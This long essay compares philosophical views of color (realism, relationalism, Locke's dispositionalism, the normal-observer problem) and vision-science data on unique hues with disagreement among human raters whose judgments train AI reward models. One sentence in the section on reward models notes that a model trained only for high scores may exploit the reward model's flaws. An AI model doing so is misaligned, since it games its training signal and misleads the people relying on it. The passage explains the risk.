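# Color realism, relationalism and differences between perceivers as a model for rater-relative quality

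## Why color might be a model for ratings of AI answers

Color realism is the view that physical objects have colors, so a ripe tomato really is red. Realists disagree about what sort of property a color is. Some hold that an object has its color on its own, much as it has its shape. Color relationalists hold that an object has a color only in relation to a viewer and viewing conditions, so the same object can have one color for one person and another for someone else. People who pass the standard tests for normal color vision still disagree about exact hues, and this is part of the motive for relationalism. Companies that train AI models on human judgments face a similar disagreement, since careful people often prefer different answers to the same question.

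Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, illustrate visual disagreement with two invented viewers, Brit and Mitt. Both have normal color vision and look at the same colored chip in excellent light. The chip looks unique green (neither bluish nor yellowish) to Brit and slightly yellowish green to Mitt. They agree that it is green, but nothing can be both unique green and yellowish green, and neither viewer will persuade the other.

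Suppose Ruth and Omar are raters, people whose judgments of AI answers a company uses to train or test a model. A user asks what to do about a landlord who is keeping her deposit. One answer gives four short steps. The other explains the law behind each step and predicts the landlord's reply. Ruth prefers the short answer and Omar the long one, though both read carefully and neither missed a mistake. Disagreements like theirs are common in the data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many of them to sensible causes, such as a prompt with two valid readings or different tastes in length, layout and technical depth. Raters also disagree over whether a model should have refused a request.

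In these cases, one perceiver may be wrong, both may be wrong, or neither may be. If the chip is unique green, Brit sees it as it is, while Mitt is right that it is green but mistaken about the shade. Byrne and Hilbert find nothing strange in this, since people also disagree about whether a picture is hanging crookedly. But nobody may ever be able to find out which of the two is right. Both could also be wrong, either because the chip is a faintly bluish green or because it has no color at all. Or both could be right, because they see different properties. Byrne and Hilbert explain this last idea by comparing color to poison. A bush can be poisonous to a human and harmless to a deer, so the question whether it is poisonous has no answer until someone specifies to whom. In the same way, the chip could be unique green to Brit and yellowish green to Mitt.

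The same verdicts are possible for Ruth and Omar. If the short answer had given a false deadline for going to court, Ruth would have been wrong to prefer it. Both raters are wrong if the two answers are equally good, or if no answer is ever really better than another and people just like some more than others. Both are right if the short answer is better for Ruth, who wants to act this afternoon, and the long one is better for Omar, who wants to understand his position first. Most people will find it much easier to accept that both are right about answers than about color chips.

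### Surfaces, eyes and unique hues

A surface reflects some proportion of the light that falls on it at each wavelength, and the whole set of those proportions is its reflectance. The light that reaches the eye depends on the reflectance and on the lamp or sky that supplies the light. *A tutorial on the physics of light and image shading* gives an extreme case: a red surface lit only by blue light may reflect nothing at all. In the retina, three types of cone cell respond to the incoming light. Their sensitivities peak at about 560, 530 and 425 nanometers, according to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, and vision scientists call them L, M and S cones, for long, middle and short wavelengths. As *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* sets out the calculation, the response of the L cones comes from multiplying three quantities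 at each wavelength λ and adding up the results:

*l* = ∫ *I*(λ) *R*(λ) *L*(λ) dλ

Here *I* is the illumination, *R* the reflectance and *L* the sensitivity of the L cone. The M and S cones have their own versions of the sum, so the retina reduces a whole spectrum to three numbers. Two surfaces with quite different reflectances can therefore match in color for an observer under a given light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) calls such pairs metamers, and because of them a color can't be equated with a single reflectance.

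The three numbers also depend on whose eye it is. A pigment over the central retina and the lens, which changes with age, both filter the light before the cones absorb it. *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* counts both among the differences between people with ostensibly normal color vision. The same chip under the same lamp can thus give Brit and Mitt different cone signals, though a difference in cone signals does not translate simply into a difference in the hue they see.

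Philosophers favor unique hues as examples because they allow an exact question. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but there are a unique red, yellow, green and blue that don't look like mixtures. Unique yellow, for example, is a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish. Byrne and Hilbert point out that the term gets its meaning from this definition, and that nobody has to learn it by looking at lemons. Two people can therefore mean exactly the same thing by "unique green" and still pick out different chips because they see the chips differently.

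### From raters' choices to scores

Raters rarely get a term that precise. They may have to say which of two answers is more "helpful", and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one person may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Raters who read the word differently have answered different questions, so their opposite choices need not be a disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such cases call for a better question. Only a difference that remains once everyone understands the question in the same way would be comparable to the one between Brit and Mitt.

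Whatever the raters meant, their choices train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of such a choice from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's answer was Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

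Developers infer scores from many thousands of such pairs. They assume that each answer has a hidden score for its prompt, and that a wider gap between two scores makes a rater more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model. To build the reward model, they often take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until the gaps between scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The choices determine only these gaps, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction. Finally, the developers train the language model that users will interact with so that its answers score well. They add a penalty if it drifts too far from its earlier behavior, because training for high scores alone may lead it to exploit the reward model's flaws.

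Most of the disagreement between raters is lost when developers build a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues write that reward models learn to predict the majority's choice, and developers filter out or discount the items on which raters disagree most. The result is a pooled reward model, which gives each answer one score for everyone. Suppose instead that developers keep every vote, and half the raters side with Ruth and half with Omar. The best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is then zero, which the model would also learn from raters who had no preference and tossed coins. Group reward models, with one score per group, and personal reward models, with one score per user, are attempts to preserve the disagreement that pooling removes.

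### Approval as evidence and approval as quality

A reward model's score is a prediction of approval, and it is a further question what approval has to do with quality. The question is an old one. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Socrates thinks that the gods love these acts because they are pious. Euthyphro thinks that the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* uses the dialogue to introduce the philosopher Crispin Wright's account of secondary qualities, which are properties, such as color or taste, that many philosophers hold to consist in a power to produce experiences in perceivers. Wright begins with an equation that both sides can accept:

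*x* is *F* if and only if *S* judges that *x* is *F*, under suitable conditions.

The dispute is over whether *S*'s good judgments that *x* is *F* track a fact that was already there or determine that fact. If *F* is "better than the other answer" and *S* is a careful rater, the question becomes whether raters' approval is evidence of an answer's quality or is what its quality consists in.

Wright thinks that shape and color fall on opposite sides of this line. A tabletop may look square to attentive people from every angle, but measuring it could still show that it isn't, so looks are only evidence of shape. In contrast, he argues that the judgments of attentive people with normal eyesight in good daylight settle which things are red. (Byrne and Hilbert disagree and think that color, like length, doesn't depend on perceivers.) Something can still seem red to someone without being red if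 the conditions aren't suitable, and Wright insists on an informative description of those conditions. If suitable conditions are simply whatever it takes to judge correctly, it is true but uninformative to say that red things are those judged red in suitable conditions. Similarly, if a company defined a careful rater as one who picks the better answer, it would be uninformative to say that the better answer is the one careful raters pick.

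Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) comes closest to drawing this distinction for AI. Coyne says raters may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise their own authority as representatives of the public. Which role fits depends on the standard for judging the answer. A dose of medicine is safe or unsafe regardless of anyone's opinion, so raters' approval of an answer that gives a dose can only be evidence that the dose is safe. But Coyne thinks the offensiveness of repeating certain song lyrics depends on what some community believes or values.

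Both readings apply in that second case, but to different people's approval. The community's attitude makes the lyrics offensive, while a single rater's verdict is only evidence of that attitude and can be mistaken. If Wright is correct, color works the same way, since one person's glance at a tomato is a fallible guide to how it looks to normal eyes in good light. A rater who speaks only for herself isn't estimating a community's attitude, and neither is a user whose own satisfaction is the whole point of the answer.

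The case of Brit and Mitt is a problem for the view that judgment determines color. Both seem to satisfy all of Wright's conditions, yet the equation makes the chip unique green if Brit is the observer and not if Mitt is. Four positions on color are relevant to this problem. Eliminativism is the view that physical objects look colored but have no colors. Dispositionalism is the view that being red is being disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, where a normal observer is the perceiver whose responses fix an object's color. Reflectance physicalism is the view that colors are types of reflectance, which do not depend on any perceiver. Relationalism is the view that colors are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Cohen defends a form of relationalism in which there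 is no such property as plain blue, only blue for this perceiver in these circumstances.

Views about color have counterparts for the quality of answers. An eliminativist about quality would say that a reward model predicts raters' approval and has nothing else to get right. If quality is like reflectance, it belongs to the answer whether or not anyone likes it, and raters detect it with varying reliability. This is plainly the right view of the South African example. A dispositionalist would identify the better answer with the one that normal raters prefer in good conditions. That suits a pooled reward model, provided somebody can say who the normal raters are. Relationalism suits personal and group models, because the short answer can be better for Ruth and the long one better for Omar without contradiction. This report constructs these pairings from two separate literatures. Byrne and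 Hilbert do not discuss AI, Coyne does not discuss color, and no published work appears to defend relationalism about color as a model for reward models.

The choice among these views affects what a company should do about Omar when other raters outvote him. Coyne reports that the designers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Such a filter makes sense if raters are meant to reproduce the designers' preferences. Agreement among raters is also a reasonable check where there is a fact for them to converge on. But if the long answer really is better for people like Omar, removing him discards the company's only information about what is good for them. This assumes that he would choose the same way again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, separates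 systematic variation from random variation, and a model can learn only from the systematic kind.

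## How much people with normal vision differ over hues

Vision scientists have asked hundreds of real people the same kind of question as the fictional Brit and Mitt. Their experiments measure how much people differ in the hues they choose and how consistent each person is. Consistency matters because if Brit chose a different chip every time, we would learn nothing lasting about either her or Mitt from their disagreement.

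### How to find someone's unique hues

Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014), in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, tested 50 people in Cambridge. All had passed the Ishihara test for color blindness, although it misses a few people with mild deficiencies. Each participant sat in a dark room at a touch screen that showed a ring of 25 colored segments, covering the whole circle of hues, on a gray background. The segments had equal luminance and, by the experimenters' measure, equal saturation, so people had to choose by hue.

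For unique red, the experimenters told participants to choose "a red that is neither too orange nor too purple," and they gave similar instructions for the other hues. After the first tap, the ring changed to show finer steps from only a quarter of the hue circle, and the participant chose again. The experimenters shifted this second ring by a random amount so that people couldn't learn to tap the middle. Participants made five choices of one hue before moving on to the next. Besides the four unique hues, they chose four mixtures: orange, purple, blue-green and yellow-green. They went through all eight hues twice in each of two sessions, held three to ten days apart. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen recorded each person's 20 choices of each hue as angles on the hue circle.

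Other experiments, such as *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, show the participant one light at a time instead of asking them to pick from a range. The participant reports whether each light looks reddish or greenish, and the computer makes the next light greener after a "reddish" answer and redder after a "greenish" one. The lights gradually approach the mixture that the person calls reddish half the time, which counts as that person's unique yellow. An experimenter can find unique green the same way by asking whether each light looks bluish or yellowish.

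### The range for unique green

Kuehni (2004), in *Variability in Unique Hue Selection*, compared ten experiments with nearly 600 observers. Six used spectral lights, which contain only a very narrow band of wavelengths, two used colors on a monitor, and two used colored chips. Observers differed most over unique green, followed by unique red. With spectral lights, one observer's unique blue could be another's unique green, and the choices for yellow and green also overlapped.

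Allen (2010), in *Locating the Unique Hues*, gives the combined ranges from Kuehni's comparison. People placed unique blue from 458 to 495 nanometers, unique green from 490 to 555, and unique yellow from 544 to 594. The visible spectrum is about 300 nanometers wide, so the range for green covers more than a fifth of it. Schmidt, Touch and colleagues (2016), in *Circuitry to explain how the relative number of L and M cones*, likewise put the variation between individuals at up to 60 nanometers. Unsurprisingly, philosophers discuss green more than any other hue. Cohen, in *Color and Perceptual Variation Revisited*, treats disagreement over unique green as a reason to accept relationalism.

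Single experiments often give narrower ranges than several experiments combined. Allen cites a 1990 study by Schefrin and Werner in which people placed unique green between 488 and 536 nanometers and unique yellow between 568 and 589. A combined range runs from the lowest choice in any experiment to the highest in any other, so it includes differences between experiments as well as between people. For example, the hue of a spectral light changes with its intensity, so two laboratories that use different intensities can get different results from the same person. Schefrin and Werner chose people aged 13 to 74 and found that unique green moves toward shorter wavelengths with age, as the lens of the eye grows more opaque.

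The effect of the method can be as large as the differences the experiments are meant to measure. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen list the average unique green from nine sets of measurements, ranging from 498 nanometers in a study with colored chips to 549 in a study with a monitor. Even their own two experiments, which had similar procedures but different participants, gave averages of 529 and 542. Most of the samples had more than 50 people, so chance differences in who took part can explain only a small part of these gaps.

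Spectral lights can't account for the disagreement over unique green. They may make people look more different than they are, because hardly anything outside a laboratory sends a single wavelength to the eye, and the visual system may have learned to correct for its own quirks only with the broad mixtures that ordinary objects reflect. When Kuehni used colored chips instead of lights, the range for unique blue shrank to between 475 and 481 nanometers, but the range for unique green was still 488 to 555 nanometers, about a quarter of the whole hue circle.

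Nanometers are also a misleading unit, and the claim that people disagree about green far more than about yellow is partly a product of using them. Allen notes that the green part of the spectrum is 63 nanometers wide but contains only seven steps of the Munsell system, a set of colored chips with roughly equal visible differences between neighbors. The yellow part is 14 nanometers wide and contains five steps. At those rates, a disagreement of 20 nanometers about yellow is as large to the eye as one of about 65 nanometers about green. In *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception*, Manalansan, Whitehead and Webster (2025) recorded unique hues as angles on a circle based on cone signals. The standard deviation between people was 6.5 degrees for green, 5.7 for yellow and 16.1 for red.

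### Stable differences and noise

The range of people's choices reflects lasting differences between them, but also day-to-day changes and careless taps. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen tested everyone twice, so they could begin to separate these. For each of the eight hues, they correlated people's median choices in the first session with their median choices in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that the first session's medians didn't help predict the second's. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.78.

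Such a correlation has a simple interpretation. Suppose that a person's result in a session is a stable personal setting plus some error that changes between sessions. If *P* is the variance of the stable settings and *E* is the variance of the errors, the expected correlation is

*r* = *P* / (*P* + *E*)

The correlation for green was 0.65, so stable differences between people would account for about two thirds of the variance in their session results. This is approximate because Bosten and Lawrance-Owen correlated people's ranks rather than the angles themselves.

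They also compared the two kinds of variance directly. Within-observer variance is the spread of one person's repeated judgments, here the two session medians, and between-observer variance is the spread of different people's typical judgments. The table gives both in squared degrees on the hue circle, beside the correlations from *Bosten and Lawrance-Owen*.

| Unique hue | Correlation between sessions | Within-observer variance | Between-observer variance | Ratio of within to between |
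|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.78 | 56.4 | 244.5 | 0.23 |
| Green | 0.65 | 52.3 | 149.9 | 0.35 |
| Yellow | 0.54 | 20.4 | 51.5 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.52 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 0.88 |

Taking square roots converts these numbers to standard deviations in degrees. For green, the standard deviation is about 7 degrees between one person's sessions and about 12 between different people's averages. For blue, the figures are 4.4 and 4.6. People's choices of blue are close together, and one person's choices vary almost as much between sessions as the averages vary between people.

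The between-observer variance includes some noise, because an average of ten choices only approximates a person's true setting. If that noise were as large as the within-observer variance, the stable share would be one minus the ratio of within-observer to between-observer variance. This gives 77 percent for red and 65 percent for green, almost identical to the correlations, and 60 percent for yellow, which is fairly close. For blue it gives only 12 percent, whereas the estimate from the correlation is about half.

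The calculation probably removes too much noise for blue. To estimate the between-observer variance, Bosten and Lawrance-Owen drew ten choices per person from both sessions pooled, so some of the change between sessions had already averaged out. Subtracting all of that change makes the stable share too small, and the error matters most when the two variances are nearly equal. A few people with large changes could also inflate a variance without much affecting a rank correlation. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen warn that the comparison is "tricky" and that a perfect separation would take an infinite number of trials. The stable share for blue could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to a half.

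Their second experiment, with 58 people in San Diego, is another reason not to rely on the figure of 0.88. In the first experiment, the scatter of one person's individual choices made up 73 percent of the total variance for blue and 54 percent for green. In the second, it made up 41 percent for blue and 43 percent for green with the most saturated colors, so blue no longer stood out. But the second experiment had only one session, so it couldn't measure changes from day to day.

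In the first experiment, more than half of the variance in individual choices of green came from the same person choosing different greens at different times. So if Brit and Mitt each tap the screen once and choose different greens, that is weak evidence of a lasting difference between them, just as one pair of opposite votes is weak evidence that Ruth and Omar have different standards. Ten choices from each would be much better evidence.

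Other studies agree that personal differences are real but disagree about how large they are compared with the noise in each person's judgments. Allen reports that some people can repeatedly place a unique hue within 2 nanometers, and that one person's range rarely exceeds 10. But he also cites Wuerger and colleagues, who compared choices in a color space whose steps look roughly equal and found that they varied only 1.5 times as much between people as within one person. *Individual differences and their implications for color perception* (Emery and Webster, 2019) describes an experiment in which 26 people rated how much red, green, blue or yellow they saw in each of 36 colors. The ratings consistently varied more between people than within one person.

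Unique hues, such as pure red or yellow, may give philosophers an exactly defined question, but people don't identify them more consistently than mixtures such as orange. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen expected the unique hues to be chosen more consistently, but the average correlation between sessions was 0.62 for the unique hues and 0.605 for the mixtures. People can also distinguish hues better in some parts of the hue circle than in others. After correcting for this, Bosten and Lawrance-Owen found that people had chosen orange more consistently than expected and red less consistently.

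### Why people agree about yellow

Most people place unique yellow between 570 and 580 nanometers if the light is reasonably large and lasts long enough. Yet according to *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, people with normal color vision can have anything from 0.4 to 13 L cones for every M cone. On a traditional account, a light looks neither reddish nor greenish when the signals from these two types of cone balance. Someone with many L cones should then need a greener light to balance them, so people should disagree about unique yellow more widely than they do.

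The usual explanation is that the visual system adjusts to the light it normally receives. Suppose a person has *a* L cones for every M cone. A light of wavelength λ then produces an L signal of *a* *L*(λ) and an M signal of *M*(λ). Over time the visual system multiplies the M signal by some factor *k*, so that the two signals balance for the average light in the environment. If *L*₀ and *M*₀ are the responses of a single cone of each type to that average light, then *a* *L*₀ = *k* *M*₀. A light looks unique yellow when *a* *L*(λ) = *k* *M*(λ), and dividing the second equation by the first gives

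*L*(λ) / *L*₀ = *M*(λ) / *M*₀

Under this model, two people with the same cone pigments and the same surroundings will agree about yellow even if one has ten times as many L cones as the other. The model is a simplification, but experiments support its main idea, since people's unique yellow shifts after they spend a long time in artificially colored surroundings.

Emery and Webster extend this explanation to color vision in general. Adapting to the world will make people's experiences more alike, as long as the world varies less than their eyes do. By the same reasoning, people who live in very different places, such as a forest and a desert, should come to see colors differently. People may also learn pure blue and pure yellow from their surroundings, because these hues lie close to the natural variation of daylight.

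The agreement weakens when very few cones are involved. Unique yellow moves to longer wavelengths as a flash gets smaller or briefer, and the local mix of cones explains only part of the change. Greene, Pandiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming*, identified individual cones in two people's retinas and aimed tiny flashes at chosen spots. Most of the flashes looked colorless. The two observers were more likely to see red or green where the numbers of L and M cones were roughly equal, and nearby S cones made no significant difference. Both observers also co-wrote the study, so the result needs repeating with more people. It suggests that the mix of cones affects the color people see at the smallest scale, even if adaptation hides its effect on the yellow of a lemon.

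Adaptation doesn't have the same effect on green. Schmidt and colleagues estimated people's cone ratios from their genes and from electrical recordings of their eyes. Unique green depended strongly on the ratio, while unique yellow did not. Their hypothesis is that the system for blue and yellow has different wiring from the system for red and green. Suppose it compares L cones with S and M cones together, and that *m* is the strength of the M signal within that pair. After adaptation, a light looks neither bluish nor yellowish when

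*L*(λ) / *L*₀ = (*S*(λ) + *m* *M*(λ)) / (*S*₀ + *m* *M*₀)

This time *m* doesn't cancel, because the visual system can turn the combined signal up or down without changing the proportions of S and M. People with different numbers of M cones will therefore choose different greens. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that processing in the retina may be enough to explain unique hues, without any later contribution from the brain.

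Cone ratios are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a person's choices for different hues are nearly independent. A denser lens or a different pigment should shift several hues at once, yet Emery and Webster report that a person's unique red doesn't predict their unique yellow. Even red and yellow together don't predict orange. Among the 19 people that Manalansan and colleagues analyzed, the correlation was 0.05 between red and yellow and 0.06 between blue and yellow. Noise alone can't explain such low values, because if each hue had a reliability of about 0.6, two hues that truly varied together would still have a measured correlation of about 0.6.

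Emery and Webster reviewed a statistical analysis of the ratings of 36 colors and found about seven separate sources of personal difference, each affecting a narrow band of hues. No single correction, such as allowing for the color of Mitt's lens, is therefore likely to make all his hues agree with Brit's. As an explanation, Emery and Webster suggest that people may learn categories such as yellow, orange and red one at a time. This is speculative, and Manalansan and colleagues still describe the basis of the variation as "poorly understood."

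### Seeing and naming

In all these experiments, people have to apply a word or description to what they see. Two people could have the same experience of a chip and still disagree about whether to call it pure green. In *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, Logvinenko and Geithner asked 173 inexperienced observers to pick out the colored papers that had a unique hue. The standard theory predicts four choices, but only 55 people made exactly four. The others chose from none to nine. Logvinenko and Geithner attribute this to ambiguity in the criteria people use to judge whether a hue is unique.

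This casts doubt on the idea that everyone means the same thing by "unique green." Even if the definition is exact, untrained people evidently don't all apply it in the same way. Experimenters can reduce the problem by naming the neighboring hues to avoid, as Bosten and Lawrance-Owen did, but people may still differ in how strictly they judge whether a red is "too orange."

*Individual differences in focal colors and color naming* (Simoncelli, Charkhtab Basim and colleagues, 2025) compared how 18 English speakers with normal color vision see and name colors. In one task, participants adjusted a color until it looked like a pure red, green, blue or yellow, or like an even mixture of two neighboring colors. In the other, they labeled a wide range of colors with eight color words or "gray." In both tasks, answers varied more between people than within one person's repeated answers. But except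 for yellow, the shade that looked purest to someone poorly predicted where that person stopped using the color's name.

Simoncelli and colleagues also used an algorithm to adjust colors so that they would look more alike to different people, but the adjustment didn't make people agree more about names. This makes it hard to attribute naming differences to differences in how the colors look, though with 18 participants the study could have missed a modest connection between the tasks. Sharing a language doesn't remove naming differences either. Emery and Webster cite a reanalysis of a worldwide survey in which speakers of different languages often named colors more similarly than speakers of the same language did.

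Researchers can also avoid color words by asking people which colors look alike. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected judgments of similarity among 58 colors, presented in threes. They used each participant's judgments to build a three-dimensional map in which colors that the person found similar lie close together. They left some judgments out when building the maps. A person's own map predicted these judgments better than other people's maps did, and better than CIELAB, a standard color space in which the distance between two colors is meant to match how different they look.

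The result is good evidence that people differ in lasting ways over which colors look similar, since a map that only recorded someone's careless answers would have no such advantage on new judgments. Disagreement about the meaning of "unique" can't explain it either. The differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001 against other people's maps and *p* < 0.0005 against CIELAB), although these values don't measure how much better the predictions were. The personal maps also fell into two clusters, one in which the colors formed more distinct categories and one in which they blended more continuously. Some of the individual variation is therefore between two types of perceiver, and a map for each type could capture part of what a single standard map leaves out.

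## Locke's dispositions, the normal observer and Hardin's eliminativism

John Locke's *An essay concerning human understanding*, first published in 1689, is the best-known source of the view that a tomato is red because it has the power to look red. Lasting differences between people with normal vision are awkward for this view. If people see the same color chip differently, anyone who holds the view has to say whose experience counts.

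### Powers and resemblance

Locke accepted the new physics of his day, which explained the material world by the size, shape, arrangement and motion of tiny particles. Bennett (2001) points out in *Two chapters on Issues in Empiricism* that it wasn't obvious how this physics could account for an apple's being green, sweet or cold.

Locke defines an idea as a perception in the mind and a quality as an object's power to produce an idea. Matter keeps its primary qualities, such as size, shape, motion and solidity, however finely it is divided. If you cut up a grain of wheat until the pieces are too small to see, each piece still has a size and a shape. Colors, tastes, smells and sounds are secondary qualities, which Locke describes as "nothing in the objects themselves but powers to produce various sensations in us."

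Primary and secondary qualities are both powers by this definition, but Rockwood (2021), in *Secondary Qualities as Dispositions*, suggests that secondary qualities are merely powers to produce ideas, while primary qualities are more than that. An object's redness is just its power to look red. A round object can cause the idea of roundness, but it would still be round in a world without minds.

Locke also claims that our ideas of primary qualities resemble those qualities, while our ideas of secondary qualities don't. When a ball looks round, something in the ball is like the roundness we experience, but when it looks red, there is only an arrangement of particles that affects light and, through the light, us. Bennett considers this incoherent, since no quality of a body resembles a sensation, and nobody's experience of a ball is round. On a kinder reading, Locke is talking about explanation.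 The ball's roundness is part of the reason it looks round, but a physicist could fully describe the surface that makes it look red without using the word "red."

Locke's arguments for treating color this way are mostly weak. He compares the sweetness and whiteness of manna, a food, to the sickness it can cause, which nobody thinks is in the manna. Bennett replies that Locke has confused a power with its effect, and should have compared sweetness with the manna's power to make people sick, which is in the manna. Locke also asks what a pestle could change in an almond except its texture, but he himself says that pounding the almond changes its color and taste. His example of water that feels warm to one hand and cold to the other is better. This is puzzling if warmth is in the water just as we feel it, but not if warmth is a power to affect us.

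Bennett still thinks Locke was right about secondary qualities, for a reason that Locke never states. A sphere rolls, leaves round dents in wax and affects measuring instruments in predictable ways. But if we already know what kind of thing an object is, learning that it is red usually tells us only how it will look. Red things have other effects, as when a driver stops at a light, but only through somebody's experience. This is why a person can be color-blind for a lifetime without noticing, while it is hard to imagine someone never finding out that they can't tell large things from small ones. The earliest record of color blindness dates from 1794, when the chemist John Dalton reported his own.

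Locke also considered whether people might see colors differently. Suppose that violets produce in one man's mind the idea that marigolds produce in another's, and vice versa. Both men have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they use the words in the same way and can never discover the difference. Locke concluded that neither man's idea is false, because a simple idea like blue only has to correspond to a power in the object to produce it, and both men's ideas do. He doubted that people differ like this, and thought it would hardly matter if they did.

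Unlike the two men in Locke's example, Brit and Mitt describe the same chip differently, and an experimenter can measure by how much. Bennett shows how to revise Locke's account to allow for the violets and marigolds. An object can have a color by causing one kind of experience in you and another in me, provided that it affects each of us consistently. This works for the flowers, since both men group the same ones together, but it can't work for unique green, because the chips that look unmixed to Brit are not the ones that look unmixed to Mitt.

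### Was Locke a dispositionalist?

A disposition is a property that an object can have without showing it. A glass is fragile even while it stands unbroken on a shelf. Philosophers have traditionally read Locke's secondary qualities as dispositions, but Matthew Stuart, Samuel Rickless and Robert Pasnau have challenged this interpretation. Their main evidence is a passage about porphyry, a red and white stone, which Locke writes "has no colour in the dark." If the stone's redness were a disposition, it should still have it in the dark.

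Rockwood replies that Locke explains in the same passage that by "vanish" he means the stone no longer produces ideas of color in us. Locke adds that its particles are arranged "both Night and Day" in a way that produces those ideas when light returns. Rockwood also points out that Locke includes yellowness in the definition of gold. If gold were yellow only while someone was looking at it, a gold ring would stop being gold when it was shut in a drawer. Stuart accepts this consequence, but it counts heavily against the interpretation.

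Stuart's second argument is based on variation. Snow looks white at noon and pink at sunset. Locke holds that all our simple ideas agree with the reality of things, so it seems the snow must really be both colors. A dispositionalist would say it is white and only looks pink. Rockwood answers that Locke treats white as part of what makes something snow and says that gold produces the idea of yellow "when placed in a due light."

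Rockwood has the stronger argument about darkness, but his reply about variation shows only that Locke favored some lighting conditions over others, not that he favored some observers. Bennett notes that Locke never mentions the condition of the perceiver, and adds the word "normal" himself because the account wouldn't be even roughly right without it. Locke also says that blue and yellow, bitter and sweet "can never be false ideas," so it is hard to see how an observer could see the wrong color. The normal observer is therefore mostly a later addition to Locke's theory.

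### The modern formula

Modern dispositionalists usually state their view like this:

*x* is red if and only if *x* is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

On the dispositional view, a tomato inside a closed refrigerator is still red because it is still disposed to look red. Some philosophers object that a mere disposition can't cause anyone to see red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Johnston replies that having the disposition consists in having some property that would cause the experience. On his account, a tomato's redness can help explain why it looks red.

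The conditions have to be normal because a white wall looks red under a red lamp. The observers have to be normal because a tomato may not look red to someone with a color deficiency, and this person's experience doesn't make the tomato less red. The phrase "look red" connects the color to an experience, so surfaces with quite different reflectances can be equally red. The phrase also contains the word "red", which the formula is supposed to explain, though dispositionalists have several ways of dealing with this circularity.

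Given the "if and only if", a tomato disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions is red, and no later discovery could show that it was really some other color. Someone who believes colors are physical properties can use similar words to say something different. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin defines redness as whatever property disposes its bearers to look red to standard perceivers in standard conditions. On his view, redness is the physical property that causes the look, and scientists have to discover what it is. But his definition also mentions standard perceivers, so he too has to say who they are.

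The formula reconciles common sense with physics, because tomatoes can really be red without their particles having any property of redness. It also explains why a person who has never seen colors can't fully understand what "red" means. Colin McGinn objects that red doesn't look like a disposition, or like anything that involves perceivers. It seems to be spread over the tomato's surface and to belong to the tomato much as its shape does. Janet Levin has defended dispositionalism against this objection, which depends on how much an experience can tell us about the nature of what we see.

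### Choosing the normal observer

The formula gives no way to identify normal observers. If everyone who passes the Ishihara test counts as normal, then Brit and Mitt are both normal, and so are the people in Bosten and Lawrance-Owen's Cambridge experiment, who all passed but chose different greens. The test checks whether people can tell certain colors apart, and two people can do this equally well while disagreeing about which green looks pure.

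If everyone who passes is normal, the formula implies that nothing is unique green. Under the formula, a chip is unique green only if it looks unique green to every normal observer in normal conditions. But the chips that different people choose as unique green cover a range several times as wide as one person's choices usually do. People at opposite ends of that range have no chips in common, so no chip looks unique green to everyone. One such pair would be enough for this result even if most people largely agreed.

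The argument doesn't show that nothing is red or green, because a ripe tomato looks red to everyone who passes the test. But if normal observers disagree about the tomato's exact shade, the formula implies that it is red without being any particular shade of red. If "normal observers" were changed to "at least one normal observer", the chip would be both unique green, because of Brit, and yellowish green, because of Mitt, which is impossible.

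Defining an object's color as the one it appears to most people works for broad colors, but there may be no chip that looks unique green to a majority. Suppose that people's settings follow a bell curve, with the standard deviation of about 12 degrees that Bosten and Lawrance-Owen found between people's averages, and that each person accepts any hue within 5 degrees of their own setting as unique green, a tolerance invented for illustration. Even the best chip would then look unique green to only about 32 percent of people. Some of the 12 degrees is noise, but removing it would raise the figure only to about 39 percent. For a majority to agree on a chip, the tolerance would have to be about 7 or 8 degrees in each direction.

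Another option is to use the average, so that unique green is the hue at the middle of everyone's settings. But people's settings for different hues are nearly independent, so someone with a typical unique green may have an unusual unique red, and there may be no one who sees all colors in the typical way. The normal observer would then be a composite of different people, and nearly everyone would misperceive the exact shade of some things.

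A committee could also choose an official observer. Existing standards, which are based on averages of people's color matches, predict which lights will look the same but not which green will look unmixed. A committee could add a rule for that, which might be useful to paint manufacturers because they need a shared standard. But the committee would learn no more about the chip by choosing Brit than by choosing Mitt, so its choice wouldn't establish which of them had been seeing the chip correctly.

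### A bitter powder

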